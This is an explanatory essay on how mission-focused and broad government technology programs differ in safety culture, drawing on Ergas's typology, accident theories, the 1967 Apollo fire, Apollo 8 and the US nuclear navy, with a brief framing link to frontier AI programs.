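# Mission-focused and broad government technology programs and their safety cultures

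## Two ways to organize a government technology program

Governments that want a new technology tend to organize the work in one of two ways. A mission-focused program has one defined goal, central direction and usually a deadline. The standard example is Apollo, which the US space agency NASA ran to put people on the Moon. A broad program spreads money and decisions over many projects or institutions and has no single end product. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, works this way. The two forms may differ in how much danger a program accepts, what happens to staff who object, and whether outsiders can examine the work. Governments now face the same choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. States may build these models themselves or leave them to companies under contract or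 oversight.

### Missions and diffusion

Much of the later writing starts from a distinction that the economist Henry Ergas drew in *Does Technology Policy Matter?* (1987), a comparison of seven industrial countries. Ergas called the United States, Britain and France "mission-oriented" because their governments pursued radical innovations to meet specific national goals, above all in defense. He called Germany, Switzerland and Sweden "diffusion-oriented" because their policies spread technical skill through industry so that firms could keep adapting, mostly in small steps. Japan combined the two approaches.

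Ergas characterized mission-oriented work mainly by its concentration. An agency set the goal centrally, usually a complex system for its own use, and supervised the project. The money went to a few technologies, and only a few large firms had the engineers and managers to take part. In 1980 the three mission-oriented countries put between 88 and 95 percent of their public research funding into the most research-intensive industries, compared with 67 percent in Germany and 71 percent in Sweden. Diffusion-oriented governments seldom set technical targets centrally. They left much of the work to industry associations and cooperative laboratories, and focused on vocational training, industrial standards and shared research.

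Ergas studied which policies helped an economy innovate. He judged missions by whether they met their product goals, kept to their original time and cost, and reached their commercial aims, but did not judge them by harm to workers or the public. Research comparing the economic effects of the two forms is also limited, as Borsato and Lorentz (2025) note in *Public science vs. mission-oriented policies in long-run growth*. In their simulation of a small currency union, raising the share of mission funding widened productivity gaps between industries, while even a little open-science funding was enough for weaker industries to survive. Neither Ergas's work nor the simulation shows which form is safer.

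The meaning of "mission" has changed considerably. *The Public Research System and the Issue of Directionality* (Foray, 2024) describes the older model, exemplified by Apollo and American research in the Second World War. One agency coordinates the work, buys the results and acts as the main operator. A few large suppliers sell to it, and scientists give up their usual freedom to choose their own problems. Newer missions address social problems such as climate change, where households and farmers have to change what they do and no agency can order them to.

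The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses this wider sense. Its *Mission-oriented innovation* defines missions as initiatives against large social challenges that are "cross-sectoral, ambitious, time bound and measurable". In September 2025 the OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* counted 241 active missions from just over 40 policy initiatives. In one European Union initiative, a hundred cities are trying to become climate-neutral, each with its own goals and governance. The OECD also warns of "mission-washing", the use of the label for projects that have little to do with the idea. A city's climate plan and a Moon rocket may both count as missions, but they have different chains of command and different hazards, so the older, narrower sense is more useful for questions about safety.

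### Six features that vary separately

Ergas's mission-oriented countries differed in ways that matter a good deal for safety, so even in the narrow sense, "focused" and "broad" are not two ends of one scale. In Britain, anonymity, committee decisions and administrative secrecy gave civil servants little interest in "rocking the boat", and results tended to stay within a small group of participants. The US government contracted out about three quarters of the research it paid for and let the results spread much more widely. Congressional scrutiny also put strong pressure on failing civilian projects, such as the supersonic airliner, though Ergas saw much less control over military ones.

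Cantner and Pyka (1999), in *Classifying technology policy from an evolutionary perspective*, objected to classifying a whole country as one type. They classified each policy measure by its design, regardless of who receives the money. Private firms developed the Transrapid, a German magnetic-levitation train, under a program with a very specific target, while universities take part in programs that exist only to spread know-how. Fusion research has a specific aim and involves companies, public institutes and universities. Urgent work can also proceed without central control. Foray's example is the Covid-19 vaccines, which large companies, start-ups, universities and governments produced at great speed, partly in competition and with nobody in overall command.

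The table compares Apollo, DARPA and four other programs on six features, each considered separately: the goal, the deadline, central control, secrecy, who does the work, and who has the authority to stop it. The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. The National Ignition Facility is a giant laser in California that compresses fuel until it fuses. US biodefense is the country's research and preparation to defend against biological attack.

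| Program | Goal | Deadline | Central control | Secrecy | Who does the work | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Land people on the Moon and return them safely | End of the 1960s | Strong, from NASA headquarters | Low | NASA centers and, mostly, contractors | NASA's leaders, the president, Congress |
| DARPA | No single end product | Separate for each project | Light over the agency, strong within a project | Mixed | Universities, companies and laboratories under contract | The agency's managers, project by project; Congress |
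| Human Genome Project | One reference sequence of human DNA | 2005, later 2003 | Shared among funders | Very low, with rapid release of data | About 20 centers in six countries | Each funder, for its own share |
| ITER | Fusion that yields ten times the heating power put in | Repeatedly moved back | Shared, through a council of members | Low | Seven members, which supply most parts themselves | The members; the French nuclear regulator can hold up assembly |
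| National Ignition Facility | Fusion ignition, largely in support of nuclear weapons work | 2012 for ignition, missed | Strong, in one laboratory | Partly classified | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and partners | The Department of Energy, Congress |
| US biodefense | Protection against attack and outbreaks | None overall | Weak, over several departments | Mixed | Government, university and private laboratories | Funders; federal regulators can suspend work on listed pathogens |

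DARPA is a broad agency made up of focused projects, so the answer to a question about its safety may differ between the whole portfolio and a single project. The Human Genome Project had the usual signs of a mission, one goal and a target date, but it also had many laboratories and several funders. The National Ignition Facility also had one goal and a target date, but a single laboratory runs it and part of its work is secret. Anyone who credits or blames "focus" for what happened in either program needs to specify which of these features was responsible.

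Programs also differ in who can stop unsafe work. A legislature can end a program's funding, but it can rarely stop a test planned for the next day. ITER and the biodefense laboratories answer to regulators that can stop hazardous work on safety grounds. In Apollo, NASA itself held that power, and it also had to meet the program's deadline.

### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986 in its report on that April's reactor explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. People in the industry began using the term before it had an agreed meaning. The same group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that "as an overriding priority" safety issues at nuclear plants get the attention they warrant.

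The group expected everyone in the industry to say that they already worked this way, so it described outward signs. One is that an operator's written policy puts safety above "the demands of production or project schedules". Another is that a large organization has an independent internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management. A third is that regulators have enough staff, money and legal power, and can use them without undue interference. These signs apply to rockets or laboratories as easily as to reactors.

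The definition carries over less well, because it describes only a good safety culture. For comparison, it is better to define safety culture neutrally, as the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organization treats hazards, warnings and bad news. Those habits may be good or bad, and they may belong to people far from the site of an accident. In 1992, the IAEA's advisory group revised its account of Chernobyl in light of new information. *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) quotes a passage from the revision that traces the accident to deficient safety culture both at the plant and "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations". In a program with hundreds of contractors, a supplier's habits may matter most.

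### Risk, dissent and outside review

Culture is hard to observe directly. Programs are easier to compare by how much risk they tolerate, how they handle internal dissent, and how open they are to outside review.

Risk tolerance can mean tolerance of technical failure, which is willingness to fund work that may not succeed, or tolerance of harm, which is willingness to accept a chance of injury or damage to staff, users or the public. People often confuse the two. The OECD describes Apollo as a high-risk endeavor that needed "room to fail", meaning room for technical failure, not for losing crews. An agency can fund ten projects that are unlikely to succeed and have all ten fail without hurting anyone.

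A system can also be reliable but unsafe. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues describe a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while poisoning its neighbors. Another of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, an unmanned NASA craft. Its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which the engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The craft crashed even though every part worked, because nobody had thought through how the parts would interact. A program's record of reliability is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

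Leveson and colleagues also distinguish organizations whose mission is safety, such as air traffic control, from most others, for which safety is a constraint on how they may reach some other goal. Pressure to reach that goal can increase risk. Apollo was an unusual mixture of the two, since President Kennedy's stated goal included both the astronauts' safe return and a deadline.

Internal dissent means objections from people who work in a program or for its contractors. The useful questions are whether an objection reached someone with the power to act on it, what that person did, and what happened to the objector. A lack of recorded objections is hard to interpret, because the design may be sound or the staff may be afraid to object.

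Outside review is done by people whom the program does not appoint, pay or direct. Few reviews meet that standard in full, so the degree of independence needs to be stated each time. The internal safety unit that the IAEA recommends is independent of the plant it monitors but not of the company. A panel of professors selected by the program is somewhat more independent, and a regulator with its own statute and budget is more independent still, even if it belongs to the same government. Reviewers also need to see the data, or their independence is of little use.

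### Two theories of accidents

High reliability theory holds that well-designed organizations can run hazardous technology with very few accidents. It grew out of work at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, which Karlene Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by Karl Weick, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. These organizations could not learn by trial and error, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial". The researchers found that they trained constantly, used backups and cross-checks, kept several channels for urgent information, and let whoever knew most make the decisions in an emergency, whatever their rank. In a focused program, a single goal should make it easier for leaders to agree that safety and performance both come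 first, and central direction can pay for the training and duplicate checks. But the organizations studied knew their technology almost completely and changed it slowly. A program hurrying to build something for the first time has neither advantage, so the theory's optimism is better justified for a mature fleet of reactors than for a first flight.

Normal accident theory holds that complex, tightly coupled systems will sometimes fail whatever their managers do. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In a complex system, small failures interact in ways that no designer foresaw. Tight coupling leaves little slack between steps, so the trouble spreads before operators can understand it. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that extra safeguards add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl,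 tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. In a later essay, *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow links such interactions to designs that favor efficiency and fast construction, and prefers networks of modules in which one part can fail without bringing down the rest. The theory implies that if a focused program builds one integrated system in a hurry, a small fault will eventually cascade, however careful the managers are. A broad program looks more like a set of modules, so each failure should do less damage.

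The two theories are hard to test against each other. Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tried hard to be safe, so he excludes both Chernobyl and the Fukushima disaster of 2011, where the operator had ignored warnings. By that rule, a program that lost a crew after its managers ignored their engineers does not confirm his theory either. A long record without accidents is weak evidence for the Berkeley group's theory, since luck may have contributed to it. Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash supports Perrow or a falling crash rate supports the Berkeley group, and see no agreed way to decide. They think the political scientist Scott Sagan's collection of near-misses with nuclear weapons could support either theory.

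They also believe that both camps misjudged their own examples. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide spacing between aircraft. The most junior sailor on a carrier may call off a landing because sending the aircraft around again over open sea is almost always safe. At a busy airport, the same decision can put one plane in the path of another. An organization can easily let anyone stop an operation only where stopping creates no new danger. Engineers can also choose, within limits, how tightly coupled a system is. This seems the strongest objection to predicting a program's accidents from its organization chart, because a focused program can build in modules and a broad one can contain a laboratory where a single leak could cause a disaster.

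### Four views and a handful of cases

Four views of how organization affects safety are worth considering, and each is best illustrated by a different program. The first is that a deadline weakens safety, and its supporters cite Apollo and the fire that killed three astronauts in 1967. The second, opposing view is that a single mission can strengthen safety, as in the US nuclear navy. The third is that a portfolio of many small projects limits risk, as at DARPA. The fourth relies on openness and on critics whom the program itself pays, which the Human Genome Project tried. Some of these views are compatible, since either a mission-focused or a broad program could be open, for example.

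A count across eight or so programs cannot settle whether mission focus makes a program more dangerous. These programs are famous, and people remember programs for their triumphs or disasters. Roberts acknowledges that most high reliability research starts with organizations that the researchers already believe are reliable, or think should be, which leaves open whether less careful ones had the same habits. Missions pose a similar problem because, as Foray points out, governments select them for special reasons and nobody can observe the same effort without the mission. The hazards also differ. A fire in a capsule kills its crew, an escaped pathogen may kill strangers, and a failed laser shot mostly wastes money. Leveson and colleagues insist that comparing likelihoods makes sense only after asking "likelihood of what?" Case histories can still show that a deadline led particular managers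 to skip a particular check, or that an outside panel got a design changed. One clear counterexample is also enough to disprove the claim that focus always makes a program more dangerous.

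## The view that a deadline weakens safety: Apollo and the 1967 fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire at Cape Kennedy in Florida killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. They were rehearsing the countdown for the first crewed Apollo flight, in a spacecraft on top of an unfueled rocket. Critics soon blamed President Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s. Senator William Fulbright traced the deaths to this "inflexible, but meaningless, goal", and the New York Times called the timetable "technically senseless". Both remarks appear in American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter of a NASA history of the launch site.

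Critics argue that a fixed date creates schedule pressure, the push to accept a hazard or skip a check to meet the date. Because Apollo's deadline was public, everyone could see a delay but not an accident it had prevented. NASA had also given a single company, North American Aviation, the contracts for the crew cabin, the service module behind it and the second stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. Dropping the company would have delayed the program more than putting up with it. In that position, managers are tempted to substitute earlier successes for tests, and people with bad news have reasons to keep it inside the program.

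NASA had openly skipped tests to save time before. In 1963 George Mueller, its head of human spaceflight, decided that the Saturn V would fly "all-up", with every stage live on the first launch, instead of being tested one stage at a time. In *Case Studies in NASA High-Technology Risk Assessment and Management*, a study for NASA's history office, the political scientist W. Henry Lambright (1998) explains that the rocket's own engineers thought this extremely risky, and that Mueller prevailed because nothing else would keep the schedule. The first all-up launch, in November 1967, went very well. Skipping a test to save time can be a good engineering decision, so critics need to show that the deadline led to a bad decision.

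### The fire

North American shipped the spacecraft to Florida in August 1966 with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and 623 more came after delivery. These counts are in the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, from NASA's official inquiry. Test teams worked on the craft around the clock and took only Christmas and New Year's Day off. NASA planned to launch it in mid-February.

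The "plugs-out" test on 27 January was meant to show that the spacecraft and rocket could run through a simulated launch on their own power. Staff received 209 pages of revisions to the procedure at 5:30 the evening before and four more pages that morning. The crew climbed in at one in the afternoon. Technicians then sealed the cabin and filled it with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure and more than three times the pressure planned for space. Many materials that are hard to light in air burn violently in such an atmosphere. According to Time magazine, the cabin contained about 70 pounds of flammable material, including nylon netting and coolant. The hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove.

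Radio faults stopped the countdown at 5:40. At 6:31 an astronaut reported a fire. The Apollo 204 Review Board reconstructed what followed from recordings and witnesses. White, in the center seat, seems to have reached for the hatch handle, as the emergency procedure required, but he could not have opened the hatch because the fire had raised the pressure inside, which held it shut, and the crew had no quick way to let the gas out. About 15 seconds after the first call, the cabin wall burst and flames spread into the launch tower. The men lost consciousness soon afterward and died from inhaling toxic gases.

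Technicians struggled back through smoke so thick that they had to work by touch. Their gas masks were designed for toxic fumes and were little use in the smoke. They needed about five minutes to get through three hatches, and the first firemen arrived about four minutes after that. The board never identified with certainty what ignited the fire, but it thought the most likely cause was an electrical arc near the floor on the left side of the cabin, where power wiring ran beside the equipment that supplied the crew's oxygen.

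### Why hundreds of trained people missed the danger

The board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous", but NASA had not classed the test as hazardous. Its staff routinely used that label for tests involving fueled rockets, certain propellants, very cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosives or altitude chambers, and the plugs-out test involved none of these. The same spacecraft had already held pure oxygen at above normal air pressure four times, for six and a quarter hours in total, during tests in an altitude chamber. Those tests fell under the hazardous label, but the launch pad test did not, even though it used the same cabin filled with the same gas.

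Because the test was not labeled hazardous, no fire, rescue or medical team stood by, and nobody had written a procedure for a fire inside the cabin. The crew had asked to practice an emergency exit at the end of the plugs-out test because the next test would use a fueled rocket, which everyone agreed was dangerous.

Past success also misled people. Crews in Mercury and Gemini, the two earlier American programs, had used pure oxygen in tests and in flight without a fire. In *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the report of the main Senate inquiry, the Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences concluded that this record had made people overconfident. The committee could find no other explanation for why hundreds of highly trained people, including astronauts, had failed to see the danger.

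Several warnings preceded the fire. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, told NASA in a commissioned study that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in the cabin's atmosphere. Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American, wrote in a journal the same year that the fire hazard was especially great on the launch pad. Oxygen fires had broken out at three American test sites between 1964 and 1966.

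NASA's engineers knew all this in a general way, but they set it aside because a fire needs a spark as well as fuel and oxygen, and they believed they had removed every possible source of one. Relying on that belief, they left out a fire extinguisher, partly because some types give off toxic fumes, and rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might open by accident in space. Each decision was defensible if the cabin could not catch fire. Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft program, recalled telling colleagues before the accident that a fire would need a spark or an astronaut with cigarettes. Jones (2019), a NASA engineer, quotes the remark in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*.

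Little of this came from the deadline. Kurt Debus, who directed the launch center, told Congress that the practice went back to Alan Shepard's flight in May 1961, about three weeks before Kennedy announced the Moon goal. The board concluded that the late changes to the test procedure did not contribute to the accident, although they look like a result of haste and left staff too little time to learn the procedure.

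The critics' best evidence came from James Webb, NASA's Administrator. In November 1967 he told the Senate committee that the redesigned spacecraft included some changes that NASA had known about before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He then mentioned the removal of combustible material, but the wording leaves it unclear whether this was one of those changes or a lesson of the fire. The astronauts had also asked for a better hatch, mainly to make spacewalks easier, and North American was saving it for later spacecraft. The deadline gave managers a reason to postpone improvements that would have made a fire less deadly, though it probably did not keep anyone from seeing the danger of oxygen.

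### Bad news about the contractor

NASA had known for more than a year that North American's work on the spacecraft and the rocket stage was late and over budget. In late 1965 Mueller asked Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed the Apollo program, to find out why. Phillips took a team to North American's plant and sent the findings to the company's president, J. Leland Atwood, on 19 December.

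The *Phillips Report* (1965) found that the first spacecraft meant for a crew had slipped by more than a year and that the estimated cost of the rocket stage had more than tripled. It also found that NASA's inspectors were catching large numbers of defects that the company's own inspectors had missed, and that hardware was leaving the factory with thousands of hours of work still to do. Mueller added a letter, which NASA has since published with the report, telling Atwood that he had "absolutely no confidence that future commitments will be met".

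The report can support either side of the argument. Phillips's team wanted to get the program back on schedule, and it treated poor workmanship largely as a cause of rework and delay. It thought the company should use fewer people and develop a "short-cut route" for problems that were holding up the program, with checks afterward that the work met normal requirements. This looks like schedule pressure, but the missed dates also led NASA to examine the factory, and a program without deadlines might have left the bad workmanship uncorrected for longer. The team returned in April 1966, and Phillips told Atwood that the company was moving in the right direction.

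NASA did not tell the Senate committee about any of this. Webb was apparently unaware of the report until after the fire. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it in February 1967, NASA officials replied that they knew of no such report. In April, Atwood told a House subcommittee that Phillips had not given the company a copy of any report. By May, Atwood and the same NASA officials were discussing the review in detail and calling it an extraordinary effort. Mondale wrote that Congress had obtained the document from an unofficial source, and accused NASA and the company of trying to mislead the committee. He thought NASA had a habit of "swamping Congress with engineering details and starving it for policy and management information".

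NASA's witnesses testified that the problems Phillips found had nothing to do with the fire. The committee recorded their testimony without adopting it as a finding. Brooke and Percy, two Republican senators who added their own comments to the committee's report, were more doubtful. They noted that nobody had established what started the fire, and that the burned spacecraft had been on the production line during Phillips's visit. They did not claim that the problems had caused the fire, but they were disturbed that the company's failings might never have come to light without a disaster. They also suspected that the company had felt secure because NASA had no other supplier.

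Brooke and Percy suggested rules that would leave less to NASA's discretion. The agency would have to alert Congress when a contract worth more than about $20 million was heading for a 15 percent overrun, when a contractor missed more than five major deadlines in a year, or when a contractor's problems called for a special review like Phillips's. The full committee asked only that NASA keep it informed of significant problems.

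Thomas Baron, a North American quality control inspector at the launch site, had also complained of poor workmanship, faulty installation and unauthorized departures from procedure. His complaints reached NASA in December 1966, and a NASA inspector interviewed him twice. NASA then asked the company to look into the complaints. The company announced Baron's dismissal on 5 January, and a senior NASA launch official received Baron's 57-page report on 26 January, the day before the fire.

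Baron's head of quality control told a reporter that the complaints were mostly true, but that Baron could not accept the small departures from procedure that such work requires. American Spacecraft recounts that NASA's historians thought both organizations had taken Baron seriously and none of the faults could have caused a disaster. That may be right, since the complaints NASA recorded did not include the danger of pure oxygen. Even so, the company Baron accused both investigated the complaints and decided whether Baron kept the job.

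### NASA investigates itself

Webb set up the Review Board on the day of the fire. Six of its eight members worked for NASA, and the other two were an Air Force safety officer and an explosives expert from the Bureau of Mines. Some of the NASA members came from offices the board was examining. One ran spacecraft operations at the launch center, and another headed reliability and quality for Apollo. The only member from outside the government, a Cornell University scientist, left within days. North American's chief Apollo engineer sat in on several meetings before a representative of the board told him he was no longer a member.

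Webb chose insiders because he thought Apollo was too complex for outsiders to investigate in good time, and that the board needed people who already knew the spacecraft and NASA's management procedures. Members of Congress, including Percy and Representative Donald Rumsfeld, were unhappy with the lack of outside investigators. During the inquiry, Debus barred launch center staff from discussing technical aspects of the accident with anyone except the board.

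The Senate committee nevertheless judged the review thorough and objective, mainly because the board was so critical of NASA. The board set up 21 panels, took the burned cabin apart piece by piece and staged a fire in a full-size copy, which burned in much the same way. It blamed both NASA and the company for inadequate safety precautions.

This is good evidence that insiders can be honest about hardware, but weaker evidence that they will examine their own superiors. NASA gave the board the results of the Phillips review, but the board's findings on management were brief. The board mentioned problems between NASA's centers and with the contractor that had led "in some cases" to an insufficient response to changing requirements. Members of Congress complained that the board had not asked whether weaknesses in management had allowed the program to get into such a state. The board was hardly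 independent of NASA. Congress was the real outsider, and it had to find the Phillips report without NASA's help.

### What NASA changed, and the date it kept

Defenders of the deadline can point to the changes NASA made after the fire. It classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous and required rescue equipment and emergency training at the pad. Engineers removed or restricted combustible material throughout the cabin, which the Senate committee considered the most important change. They also adapted the spacecraft so it could use air on the ground. At a May 1967 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo Accident* (1967), Atwood told senators that the new hatch would open outward in less than five seconds.

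NASA also created an Office of Flight Safety, separate from the office that ran the flights, to review design, manufacturing, testing and operations. Congress used NASA's budget law for 1968 to create an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review the agency's plans and warn the Administrator about hazards and weak safety standards. Neither body was fully independent, because the safety office belonged to NASA and the Administrator appointed the panel, which could only advise. NASA's safety offices lost much of their influence during the space shuttle program.

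All this raised the estimated cost of Apollo by $472 million, or about 2 percent, and delayed the first flight with a crew. By January 1968 NASA expected that flight to be 17 or 18 months late, and it took place that October, almost 20 months late. The Senate committee found no fault with the delay and wrote that safety had to come first "even at the expense of target dates".

The same committee strongly defended the deadline. It called the schedule "an essential and significant management tool", without which the program would need "more and more time and more and more money". On this view, a date makes thousands of people finish their work in the right order, while a program without a firm schedule has its own dangers, such as strained budgets and staff who leave. The committee did not compare Apollo with any program that lacked a date, so this was a judgment from experience more than a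 finding. Brooke and Percy were less attached to 1969. They called the goal "more incentive than directive" and thought that landing in the 1970s for the sake of safety would be no disaster.

These events refute the claim that a program with a famous deadline cannot stop for safety. NASA stopped for well over a year and kept the same goal and main contractor while it rebuilt the spacecraft. A more modest version of the critics' view survives, because NASA made these changes after the highly publicized deaths of three men, when delay was easy to justify. The delay also used up spare time in the schedule without moving the final date. The committee thought the fire had reduced but not eliminated the chance of a landing before 1970. To keep that chance, NASA would have to move faster later.

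### Risk estimates and Apollo 8

NASA made this choice without an official estimate of the odds. Early in the program, Shea's team had calculated that, even if every system performed as well as the best so far, 30 astronauts would die before three came home safely from the Moon. Jones writes that the Administrator feared such numbers "could do irreparable harm" if the public saw them, and NASA abandoned this kind of analysis. Jones believes that the early estimates frightened engineers into taking extraordinary care, and that dropping the method made the later shuttle more dangerous.

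The estimate was certainly too pessimistic for the spacecraft that NASA eventually built. It implied that about one crew in eleven would survive, and all nine crews that flew to the Moon came back. But nine safe returns do not show that the flights were safe. If each flight had a one-in-ten chance of killing its crew, all nine crews would still return almost 40 percent of the time. NASA could have improved the calculation but dropped it instead, partly to protect public support, so outsiders lost a way to judge how much danger NASA was accepting.

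In the summer of 1968 the landing date was again in doubt. The lunar lander had reached Florida with more than 100 deficiencies. In April the second Saturn V, which was uncrewed, had shaken so violently that a crew would have had to abort the flight, if they survived. George Low, who had taken over the spacecraft program after the fire, proposed that the next Saturn V carry a crew around the Moon that December without the lander. The main argument was the deadline, though Low and his colleagues also knew of intelligence reports that the Soviet Union might send cosmonauts around the Moon by the end of the year. When NASA's managers met on 14 August, the head of the astronaut office called the flight the "only chance" to reach the Moon before the end of 1969, according to American Spacecraft's *Tastes of Triumph*.

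The plan's one obvious danger was that, without a lander, the crew of Apollo 8 would depend on a single engine to leave lunar orbit. The lander's engine could have brought them home if the main engine failed. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* reports that Mueller checked the main engine's history and found four failures in 3,200 firings, none of them in the version that would fly. NASA was thus willing to count failures for one component, but Phillips told reporters that he would not calculate "a set of probability numbers" for the mission as a whole.

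Managers argued about the flight for three months. Mueller doubted that the gains justified the risk and was still undecided in early November. Webb was shocked when he first heard of the plan, and allowed preparations only on condition that an earlier flight, Apollo 7, test the spacecraft in Earth orbit. The flight plan let the crew cut the mission short at several points, either by staying near Earth if anything looked wrong or by looping around the Moon and returning without orbiting it. Frank Borman, the mission's commander, persuaded planners to limit the number of orbits and pressed for late improvements to the engine. On 10 November almost all the contractors' executives supported the full mission, though one preferred the simpler loop.

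Outsiders had much less say. Webb briefed President Johnson, and two science advisory committees favored the mission. But until 12 November, less than six weeks before launch, NASA told the public only that Apollo 8 would build on Apollo 7. When NASA announced the plan, its leaders denied that Soviet competition had influenced them. Lambright found that the managers had certainly considered it, and that at a meeting the day before the announcement someone had suggested presenting the decision as a matter of logic.

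Apollo 8 circled the Moon ten times and returned safely on 27 December 1968. Lambright calls it a textbook example of successful risk management, although one good result cannot prove that the odds were good. In 1970 an explosion crippled Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon, and its crew survived by using their lander as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 carried no lander, so Borman's crew would not have had that option. NASA accepted a serious hazard to meet a date, as critics of deadlines would expect, but this time its managers had identified the hazard and left themselves ways to turn back. They faced the same deadline in 1967 and 1968, so the deadline alone cannot explain why they overlooked the fire hazard but spent three months debating the risks of Apollo 8.

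## The view that a single mission can strengthen safety: the US nuclear navy

Supporters of focused programs can cite the US nuclear navy in reply to Apollo's critics. The submarine Nautilus first went to sea on nuclear power in 1955, and the Navy has since run hundreds of reactors, most of them close to where sailors eat and sleep, without reporting a reactor accident. One organization, Naval Reactors, is responsible for all of them from design to disposal. It is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and it works only on ship propulsion.

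The argument that a single mission can strengthen safety draws on the high reliability theory of Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) used this theory to compare Naval Reactors with NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. On this view, a single purpose makes safety part of the mission, because a warship with a suspect reactor is of little use and foreign governments might not let it dock. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) says its ships are welcome in more than 150 ports abroad because of its reliability.

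Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the program for more than 33 years, emphasized personal responsibility, which he thought could "only reside and inhere in a single individual". This view is in tension with the findings of the Berkeley researchers, who admired backups and cross-checks, because when several people check the same work, each may assume that another has looked properly. Naval Reactors tries to combine the two approaches by having one named engineer and many reviewers for each decision.

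### How Naval Reactors makes a decision

NASA (2003) described the procedure in *Naval Reactors Safety Assurance*, a study it conducted with the Navy's help. A technical decision usually starts at one of two government-owned laboratories that work only for the program. Engineers there write a recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would accept. Experts in related fields review the recommendation, and the engineers must record any dissent and explain why they did not follow it.

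At headquarters, one engineer takes charge of the reply, consults colleagues and writes it. Copies go to every section that has to agree, and a pink copy goes to the director, who can put the reply on hold. If engineers still disagree after their section heads have stepped in, the objectors write a dissent and the director decides. Nobody may use email for any of these steps.

Managers must also look for disagreement, and when nobody objects to a proposal, they must examine it critically themselves. Rickover wanted staff who could argue forcefully for opposing views as well as their own, and he wanted important issues put in writing because weak arguments are easier to spot on paper. The director also hears bad news from the heads of field offices and contractors, who speak to him privately at least every two weeks, and from ship captains, who write to him at least every quarter. The main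 contractors receive a fixed fee without bonuses, so they earn nothing extra by finishing early.

The director's eight-year term is the longest set by law for any US military post. A director who stays that long is likely to face the consequences of his own decisions. But directors can leave early, as Admiral John Richardson did after serving from 2012 to 2015. The current director, Admiral William Houston, was in his third year when he testified to the Senate in April 2026. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, said that he still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself, as Rickover did, and that he had led sea trials on two new submarines in 2025. Few heads of technical agencies expose themselves to the dangers of their products in this way.

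### Who may waive a requirement

The Columbia board thought the most important feature of the Navy's programs was their technical authority, a body that owns the safety requirements, alone may waive them, and is separate from the managers of cost and schedule. A manager who has promised a ship by a certain date will be tempted to decide that a missed requirement does not matter. Under a technical authority, the manager has to persuade someone who gains nothing from meeting the date. The board wanted NASA to create such a body, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

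Naval Reactors fits this description only in part. It controls the requirements for a submarine's reactor independently of the Navy's shipbuilding managers. Within Naval Reactors, however, the project officers and technical section heads all report to the same director, who is responsible for both the work and its safety. The reactor safety section reviews proposals on equal terms with the other sections and has no veto. NASA's team concluded that this structure was closer to the space shuttle program's than to that of SUBSAFE, the Navy's program to keep submarines from flooding. If Naval Reactors is safer than the shuttle was, its structure cannot be the main reason. More plausible explanations are its technically trained leadership, long careers and habit of writing down dissent, which are harder to copy than an organizational structure.

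### The loss of Thresher and the start of SUBSAFE

SUBSAFE is a much clearer example of separate technical authority. The Navy created it after the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan described the most likely sequence of events to Congress (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003).

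Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers used a new ultrasonic method to inspect 145 of them, on condition that the inspection did not delay the ship. About 14 percent of those joints were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints. One or more probably gave way and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the pipes.

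The inspection is a good example of schedule pressure. The yard had found a serious fault in a small sample and did not stop to check the rest. The sinking also shows that "no reactor accident" may mean little to a crew. Thresher's reactor did not melt or explode, so the sinking does not count against Naval Reactors' record, but the reactor's shutdown left the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface.

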